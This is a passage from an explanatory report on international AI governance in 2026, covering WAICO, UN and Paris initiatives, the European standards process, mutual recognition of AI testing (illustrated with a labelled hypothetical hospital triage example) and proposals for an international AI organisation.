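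### The World AI Cooperation Organization

Ten days after the Dialogue opened, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). China had proposed it on 26 July 2025 in response to developing countries' calls to close the gap in AI, according to the state broadcaster CGTN (2026).

Ten of the founding members are in Africa and 12 are in Asia, according to Stan's *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (2026). The Asian members include Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan. Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela, Russia, Belarus and Serbia also signed. Five more countries, including Iran and Vietnam, signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026), bringing the total to at least 34. These accounts name neither the United States nor any EU member state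 as a signatory.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement on the Establishment* (2026) describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It aims to promote cooperation and global governance, and to ensure that AI develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The agreement does not make WAICO part of the UN, but commits it to the purposes of the UN Charter. Those purposes include encouraging respect for human rights, so the agreement refers to rights at least indirectly.

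WAICO's powers are much less clear than its aims. Neither the ministry's announcement nor Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) mentions any authority to make binding rules, inspect AI developers or punish violations. Neither explains how members will vote, who will fund the organization, or how many countries must ratify the agreement before it takes effect. Many of the governments that signed will need their parliaments' approval to ratify it.

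China's critics can point out that Jia called the UN the "main channel" for AI governance on 6 July, ten days before his government founded WAICO as a separate body. China's defenders can reply that the UN's budget is too small to meet developing countries' needs, and that WAICO could supply training and equipment while the UN sets the direction. UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing, which suggests that he did not regard WAICO simply as a rival. A good test will be whether members can use WAICO's help to adapt American or European models as well as Chinese ones.

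WAICO's members are not a bloc with one set of values. Brazil joined WAICO but also signed a declaration on reforming international cooperation, alongside the EU, Canada, India and others. Joining several groups makes sense for a country that wants computing power, as long as none requires what another prohibits.

### From New York to Bridgetown

According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 national statements at the General Assembly's general debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five mentions four years earlier. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) later put the number of leaders who raised concerns about AI at 135. But in *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, Jahangir and Hendrix (2026) quote governments outside the main AI powers to show that the leaders wanted incompatible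 things.

Türkiye's president called for a UN convention on AI, and the prime minister of Barbados wanted every state to have a chance to shape the rules. Argentina's president argued against regulating AI in advance, saying this would let some people limit what everyone else can create. Nigeria's vice president, delivering the president's speech, said his country would not "surrender our technological future to paranoia". Pakistan's foreign minister took calls to slow the development of advanced AI seriously but warned that this must not become "a new form of gatekeeping".

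A country's support for a treaty shows little about what the treaty would contain. Türkiye wants a binding convention, but it did not mention human rights in July, and it prosecutes people for insulting its president. A treaty that Türkiye would ratify might not mention satire, or might even let governments require chatbots to refuse requests for it.

On 23 September, France convened the Security Council's first meeting devoted to the safety risks of advanced AI, including the loss of human control. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". This fits the American vote against the panel's members, but the US has made a narrow agreement with China about AI incidents, according to the Center on International Cooperation. Both governments benefit from knowing when an AI system, rather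 than an enemy, caused a failure, and such an agreement does not let other countries decide what American companies may build.

Smaller groups have gone further than the Dialogue in written proposals. In September, Finland and Norway called for independent evaluation of the most advanced models, testing before release and common standards. They also called for governments to explore setting up an international institution. Twenty-two leaders supported the call at its launch, according to the Norwegian government.

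On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reported that the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

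Guterres and the government of Barbados hosted an AI safety summit in the capital, Bridgetown, on 23 November to help countries that lack the means to deal with AI's growing risks. That day, Guterres called on governments to develop within a year a global framework for managing these risks, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026). He also wanted international oversight to keep the technology under human control.

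A binding treaty within a year is very unlikely. The Council of Europe's convention on AI still lacked a date for taking effect more than two years after its adoption, even though it had far fewer negotiators. A voluntary framework is more realistic, and a process that could produce one already exists. The second Dialogue meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, and its co-chairs, from Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea, must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on priorities. But Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, so his successor will have to decide how hard to press for an agreement.

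| Initiative | Participants | What they accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Global Dialogue, July 2026 | Nearly 170 states | No new duties |
| WAICO, July 2026 | At least 34 states | An agreement to found an organisation, subject to ratification |
| Finnish and Norwegian call, September 2026 | 22 leaders at launch | A political appeal for testing and common standards |
| US–China agreement, 2026 | Two states | Cooperation on AI incidents |
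| Paris Call, November 2026 | Six states and ten companies | Incident alerts, and outside testing "where appropriate" |

### One central body or many

Before any of these bodies existed, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) asked in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* whether one international organisation should replace the growing number of separate efforts. They looked at how governments had organised cooperation on trade, the environment and weapons. A central body can have more influence over states, and small governments can follow its work more cheaply than that of a dozen separate forums. But it can also be slow and hard to reform, and its rules are likely to be weaker the more countries it tries to include.

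"Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?" concludes that a central body could work well if it were carefully designed and covered a coherent set of issues, but that a badly designed one could be worse than having many bodies. According to the paper, the many bodies will probably persist for now, and it recommends watching whether they learn to coordinate.

Attendance at the first Dialogue supports the argument about participation. The panel cites a UN estimate that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, were not engaged in major discussions of AI governance, but most governments came to Geneva. In 2027 they can attend the Dialogue in May, a separate AI summit in Geneva in June, and possibly a Japanese summit. The United Kingdom also plans to make AI central to its presidency that year of the G20, a group of large economies. A foreign ministry with two people working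 on technology will have to miss some of these meetings or attend unprepared.

But the Dialogue also shows the trade-off between broad membership and strict rules. In the Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), Joris de Mooij writes that the inclusiveness that makes the process legitimate also makes it harder for governments to reach substantive agreements. The smaller initiatives did not produce strict rules either. The Paris Call had only sixteen signatories, and they still made outside testing conditional on its being "appropriate".

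Slowness is a disadvantage of a universal body, though not a decisive one. Governments agreed to create the panel and the Dialogue in September 2024, and the Dialogue first met 22 months later. China took less than a year to go from proposing WAICO to the signing. This comparison is a little unfair to the UN, because China could choose whom to invite and WAICO has not made any rules yet. Meanwhile, according to the panel, the best score on FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. A body that takes nearly two years to arrange a discussion would struggle to set safety limits for systems that improve this quickly.

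Several people have proposed a more powerful body with a narrower task. In *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), OpenAI's leaders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever suggested an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The new agency would inspect AI projects above a certain level of capability and test whether they met safety standards. In *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a UN advisory body considered such an agency but did not recommend one at that stage. It proposed the scientific panel and the Dialogue instead, but thought stronger powers might become necessary if the risks grew.

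The comparison with nuclear inspections has limits. IAEA inspectors can weigh uranium and put seals on it, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them onto ordinary disks. An agency could more easily inspect the large data centres that developers need to train the most capable models. But the IAEA refers serious violations to the UN Security Council, where the United States and China can each veto a response. An AI agency that did the same could not overrule these two countries, which together have 90% of the computing power.

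If every country except the United States joined an AI agency, its members would have only a quarter of the computing power in the largest clusters. WAICO has the same problem. The Paris Call partly avoids it by recruiting American companies directly, but a company can drop a voluntary promise, and the US government could forbid companies to admit foreign inspectors. An agency could still be useful without the United States if its members made inspections a condition of selling AI in their markets, but they would have to be willing to go without the best American models.

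The Center on International Cooperation's *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes a compromise between one body and many. Governments would negotiate one framework instrument with annexes to bring the scattered initiatives together. Countries that wanted strict testing could start with an annex on it if the framework let each state choose its annexes. As with any framework convention, governments might never agree on the most important annexes. Kratsios's speech suggests that the United States would object even to the framework.

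Existing bodies have begun to work together in small ways. The panel presents its evidence to the Dialogue, and it planned to hold its second meeting in person in Barbados in November 2026. But at least two separate arrangements now cover incidents, one among the signatories of the Paris Call and one between the United States and China. If an AI agent broke into hospitals in a country that belonged to neither, that country's government might have no right to a warning. Incident warnings are a strong case for a central body because nearly every government would want them, and receiving them would not require anyone to accept another country's values.

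A central body would be much less suitable for rules about what an assistant may say about religion or politics. Altman and his co-authors left such questions to individual countries rather than to their proposed agency. This would make it easier for countries to agree on the agency, but they already disagree about whose rule should apply when a model trained in one country answers a user in another.

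## Technical standards, certification and mutual recognition

Governments that disagree about whose rules should apply to an AI system can still agree on how to test it. Engineers write these agreements as technical standards, which are published requirements or methods for a product or an organisation. Following a standard is usually voluntary, but a law can make it very hard to avoid.

### How a standard gains legal force

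Most international AI standards come from a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). National standards bodies send experts to write a draft, then comment and vote on it. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. A country can therefore be outvoted, but this has little effect on it because the standard has no legal force of its own.

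EU law gives some standards much more weight. Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical details to standards. The European Commission described the procedure for the AI Act in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests standards from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint committee, JTC 21, drafts the standards and invites public comment. The Commission checks each finished standard against the Act and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

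Once the Commission has cited a standard, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the parts of the Act that the standard covers. A company may use another method, but must show that the method is good enough. Member states and the European Parliament can object to a cited standard, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

The first standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on the quality management systems that Article 17 requires of companies providing high-risk AI. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* says it was adopted on 12 July 2026, with legal effect from 14 October. Companies also need standards on risk management, cybersecurity and logging, among others, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) says that EN 18286 "changes everything". The draft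 of CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) went out for comment only in May, and the high-risk duties begin in December 2027.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the final vote on a delayed standard if the comment round goes well. According to their *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), the committee will then deal with any comments in the next version. If a patients' group finds a flaw in a draft, the flaw may therefore gain legal force before the committee addresses it.

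### What standards fix and what they leave open

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, sets out how organisations should manage AI. A company must write an AI policy, assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, keep records and audit itself. An outside auditor can certify that it does so. But the company sets its own objectives and decides which risks to accept. Two suppliers of hospital software could both be certified even if one tolerates missing 2% of emergencies and the other 10%.

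The IEEE, a professional association of engineers, has published a series of standards on ethical design. Under IEEE 7000 (2021), a design team identifies the people a system will affect, asks which of their values it could help or harm, ranks those values, and turns them into requirements that engineers can trace. IEEE 7001 (2021) provides a scale from 0 to 5 for grading a system's transparency to each of several groups, such as users and accident investigators.

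| Standard | What it fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company must assess its AI's effects on people | Which effects are acceptable |
| IEEE 7000 | The steps for identifying and ranking values | The ranking itself |
| IEEE 7001 | A scale for measuring transparency | The level a given system needs |
| EN 18286 | The management procedures for Article 17 | Limits on performance, such as error rates |
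| China's TC260-003 | A chatbot must refuse at least 95% of the forbidden test questions | The exact wording of the questions |

Standards that fix only a process are easier to use across borders, because a company in Riyadh and one in Stockholm can follow the same steps and rank values differently. For the same reason, a buyer can learn little from a certificate about what the system will do. *AI Certification* (Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett, 2021) warns of two common failures. A company may display the certificate without changing its practice, or it may follow the rules faithfully and still not achieve the scheme's purpose. The second failure is a particular risk with process standards, since a company can carefully document its decision to sell a biased product.

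Governments also disagree about the value of the same standard. Colorado's repealed 2024 law would have let a company that had found and fixed a violation cite its compliance with ISO/IEC 42001 as part of its defence. The European Commission decided that the standard was unsuitable for Article 17 of the AI Act because it defines risk too differently. ISO defines risk as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives, while the Act defines it as the probability and severity of harm. A company may therefore manage risks to its profits well and still harm patients.

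### One test for three jurisdictions

Under a mutual recognition agreement, one jurisdiction accepts another's tests or approvals as sufficient. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) describes how the IEC applies this approach to electrical goods. Its testing bodies review one another's work, and countries may not repeat a test that another member has already done. Interoperability can be looser than mutual recognition. Medical device regulators in Australia, Brazil, Canada, Japan and the United States rely on a single audit of a manufacturer's quality system, but each decides for itself whether to allow a device.

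Suppose hospitals in jurisdictions A, B and C want to use an AI system that raises an alarm when an arriving patient needs immediate treatment. A laboratory in A tests it on the records of 1,000 patients from the ethnic majority, including 200 emergencies, and 1,000 from a minority, including 100 emergencies. All three jurisdictions require that the shares of emergencies the system catches in the two groups differ by at most five percentage points. It catches 90% in each group, so A approves it. B and C accept A's approval, so the developer pays for one test instead of three.

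C then adopts a different fairness measure. The share of alarms that signal real emergencies must now be similar for both groups, again within five points. In the test, that share was 69% for majority patients and 50% for minority patients, so the system now fails in C, although it has not changed. The shares differ because emergencies are less common among the minority patients, and the same error rates therefore produce more false alarms for each real one.

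The developer could change the score that triggers an alarm for one of the groups. The figures are invented to illustrate a real trade-off.

| Version | Emergencies caught, majority | Emergencies caught, minority | Alarms that are real, majority | Alarms that are real, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 180 of 200 (90%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 180 of 260 (69%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |
| Fewer alarms for the minority | 180 of 200 (90%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 180 of 260 (69%) | 70 of 105 (67%) |
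| More alarms for the majority | 190 of 200 (95%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 190 of 346 (55%) | 90 of 180 (50%) |

Raising fewer alarms for minority patients meets C's requirements, but the system then misses 30 of their emergencies instead of 10 and fails the requirements in A and B. Raising more alarms for majority patients barely meets the requirements in all three jurisdictions, and it adds 76 false alarms that could delay other people's treatment. Both changes also treat patients differently because of their ethnicity, which the law may prohibit.

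C can no longer rely on A's approval, but it can still use A's test results. If the laboratory kept each patient's score and outcome, C needs only to do a new calculation with those records. An agreement to recognise test results can therefore continue despite a disagreement about fairness that would end an agreement to recognise approvals. A's results would not be enough if C also had a large minority that was missing from A's records.

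Recognition can also end for political reasons. The EU and Switzerland accepted each other's medical device approvals until May 2021, when new EU rules took effect. The EU had declined to update their recognition agreement during a wider dispute about its relations with Switzerland, and Swiss manufacturers then had to meet the requirements for manufacturers outside the EU.

### Certifying whole jurisdictions

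Mutual recognition depends on countries trusting each other's inspectors. Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization (IAIO) to check those inspectors. It would certify jurisdictions rather than companies and cover only civilian AI, mainly the most capable models. Governments would first have to agree on minimum standards.

National regulators would inspect companies. The International AI Organization (IAIO) would inspect the regulators to check whether each country had adopted the standards and could enforce them. A small country could ask the IAIO to inspect its companies too, but the country would impose any penalties itself. This arrangement is modeled on civil aviation, where a UN agency audits each country's safety oversight, and the United States can ban airlines from countries whose oversight doesn't meet the standards.

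Trager and colleagues sketch a licensing system that the IAIO could require every country to adopt. It would cover models trained with more than about 10²⁴ calculations, the firms that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 specialised chips. Before building such a model, a firm would tell its regulator about the data, training methods and hardware. The firm or an outside evaluator would assess the model's dangers. Data centres would have to turn away unlicensed firms.

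Members would punish an uncertified jurisdiction by banning imports of goods made with its AI, and could also refuse to sell it chips. They might have to write these bans into their own laws to keep their certificates. Punishing a violator usually harms the punisher too, so each country would rather leave it to the others. With the bans in law, punishment would be automatic, and countries would have to act together to prevent it.

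Trager and colleagues argue that similar systems work, citing a fall in civil aviation accidents from 41 in 1944 to 23 in 2019, while passenger numbers grew many thousandfold. Better aircraft must explain much of this decline. They also report that 76% of countries complied with international recommendations against money laundering in 2022, up from 36% in 2012. This increase is better evidence that pressure changes countries' rules than that it reduces money laundering.

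Imports made with uncertified AI would be hard to police. A customs officer can see which airline owns a plane, but not whether an engineer used an uncertified model to design a pump. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and want export controls to evolve to address this.

Secrecy is another difficulty. The IAIO could write better standards if it knew the newest training methods, but governments would not want rivals to learn them. Inspection by national regulators keeps most secrets within the country, though other countries then have to trust the regulator's findings. Trager and colleagues suggest confidentiality agreements and restricted access, and concede that these would probably not fully solve the problem.

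The penalty would also be least credible against the leading AI countries, whose models and markets few governments would give up. Trager and colleagues warn that if a key state left, other members might follow. They suggest reserving seats on the governing board for the countries with the most advanced AI. This might persuade those countries to join, but it would make the body look less fair to everyone else.

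The proposal is best suited to dangers that every government fears, such as AI-designed biological weapons. Trager and colleagues think it could also cover algorithmic bias, but then a jurisdiction might lose its trade for choosing a different fairness measure. They hoped a summit would start the process and governments would agree on the structure within six months. By December 2026, governments had not created such an organisation.

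### The Cambridge study of regional forums

Turobov, Coyle and Harding (2025), researchers at the University of Cambridge, doubt that countries need the same rules. For *Pragmatic pluralism*, they studied 327 documents on AI from 2015 to 2024: 72 from APEC (a forum of Pacific economies), 85 from ASEAN (an association of Southeast Asian states), 99 from the African Union and 71 from the G20. A language model first sorted the text by theme. The researchers then checked the quotations, developed the themes by hand, and mapped which forums shared them. They linked a forum to a theme only if its documents mentioned the theme at least eight times.

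All four forums gave priority to the same ten themes, including education, work, gender equality and climate policy, but they proposed different tools for similar problems. To reduce bias, APEC favoured regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under a regulator's supervision. ASEAN wanted organisations that use AI to have safeguards against discriminatory decisions, the African Union wanted to narrow the underlying social gaps, and the G20 wanted more representative data. Turobov and colleagues call such tools functionally equivalent, because a rule's effect matters more than its form. They advise negotiators to stop demanding that partners copy their laws and instead ask partners to show how different rules achieve the same protection.

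This is good advice when countries share a goal. If ASEAN's safeguards and the EU's rules both kept a lender from rejecting people because of their ethnicity, neither side would gain much by making the other rewrite its laws. The triage case is different because A and C both want fairness but disagree about which results are fair.

The study also does not show that the tools work equally well, because its evidence consists of policy documents and press releases, not measurements of bias before and after a rule. The EU can fine a company that breaks its data protection law, while ASEAN's guide to AI ethics is voluntary. Some of the shared themes, such as "digital transformation", are so broad that agreement on them means little. AI ethics was not among the ten shared themes and was a priority for only three of the forums.

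The four forums are not independent of each other either. Indonesia belongs to three of them, and the African Union is itself a member of the G20. APEC and the G20 include both the United States and China, which weakens the claim that these forums offer a third path between the two.

Turobov and colleagues did find a serious disagreement about data. APEC and the G20 want data to move freely across borders because this helps trade. The African Union and ASEAN put more emphasis on local control, partly to keep foreign companies from taking all the profit. They treat both approaches as sensible responses to different economic positions and accept that no single policy could combine them. A company that wanted to test the triage system on African patients might therefore have to send the software to a laboratory in Africa instead of bringing the records to Europe.

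### Official comparisons and joint tests

In 2023 the US standards agency NIST and Singapore's media and technology regulator published a "crosswalk" showing which parts of NIST's framework for managing AI risks correspond to which parts of AI Verify, Singapore's testing framework. A company that uses one framework can therefore reuse its records for the other. Both frameworks are voluntary, and neither government promised to accept the other's assessments.

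Comparisons of texts also miss a lot. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) leaves out court rulings, most voluntary company commitments, and military rules. Governments often keep military rules secret, so a researcher who finds none cannot tell whether any exist.

National AI institutes have gone further by testing models together. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) cites a joint American and British test of OpenAI's o1 model in 2024, before the model was released. The two institutes ran separate but complementary tests of what o1 could do in cyberattacks, biology and software development.

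Singapore's institute led a larger exercise, which it reported on in 2025, covering two models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi. Institutes from several countries translated more than 6,000 prompts about crime, privacy and other risks. The models' safeguards varied between languages, and automated grading sometimes differed from human grading. A regulator in Nairobi therefore has reason not to rely on a safety test done only in English. Joint tests could build the trust that mutual recognition needs, but the institutes generally have no power to approve a product, so other countries do not yet have any approval to recognise.

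### Who sits on the committees

In July 2025 the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the Ombudsman that a few large technology companies dominated the AI standards. The Commission replied that it had no official figures, but cited a questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of JTC 21's experts. This is weak evidence of balance, because an independent expert may be a consultant with corporate clients. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, so outsiders cannot check whom the experts work for.

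Numbers are also a poor measure of influence. Writing standards takes years of meetings, which a large company can afford more easily than a charity. The EU tries to compensate with grants, which average €1.37 million a year for the consumer association ANEC and €366,000 for the European Trade Union Confederation. The grants cover work on all kinds of standards, not just those for AI. Some of these groups have had a real part in the work. ANEC's experts contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, according to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), and a trade union representative leads the committee's group on inclusiveness.

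The Commission rejected a proposal to hold committee members to the conflict-of-interest rules for its own advisers, because those rules would exclude AI developers, whose knowledge the committee needs. This is a fair objection to banning the developers but not to publishing their names. People outside Europe are even less well represented. A Kenyan hospital may buy a triage system built to European standards, but Kenya has no vote in CEN or CENELEC.

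### Whether technical bodies may settle moral questions

Defenders of the European system can say that elected legislators set its aims and the committee only works out the details. The Commission reviews the result, and companies remain free to comply in another way. The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration in her decision of 25 November, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), and accepted that the Commission's review was meaningful. She still encouraged the Commission to press for more openness.

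The public has no access to the agendas and minutes of JTC 21. The Commission argues that drafts are not part of EU law until it cites them, so there is no overriding public interest in disclosing how the committee wrote them. But by the time a standard has legal effect, the committee has already made its choices. People can comment on a draft, but they are not told which alternatives the committee rejected or who opposed them.

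The Commission's checklist shows how hard it is to separate technical questions from moral ones. It calls for standards that avoid interpreting the law but are clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. The AI Act requires "appropriate" measures against bias, and a committee can hardly turn that word into a reproducible test without interpreting it. If the committee required triage software's alarms to be equally reliable for every patient group, hospitals could miss more emergencies among minority patients, and engineers have no special authority to decide whether that is acceptable.

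Standards bodies have the expertise to measure how a system's performance differs between groups. A standard could require laboratories to report, for every group, the share of emergencies a system catches and the share of its alarms that are real. Each legislature could then decide how large a gap between groups to allow. Choosing what to measure is also partly a moral decision, since no limit can apply to a harm that nobody records. But that choice is easier to correct, because a country can ask for another measurement without asking the others to change their laws.
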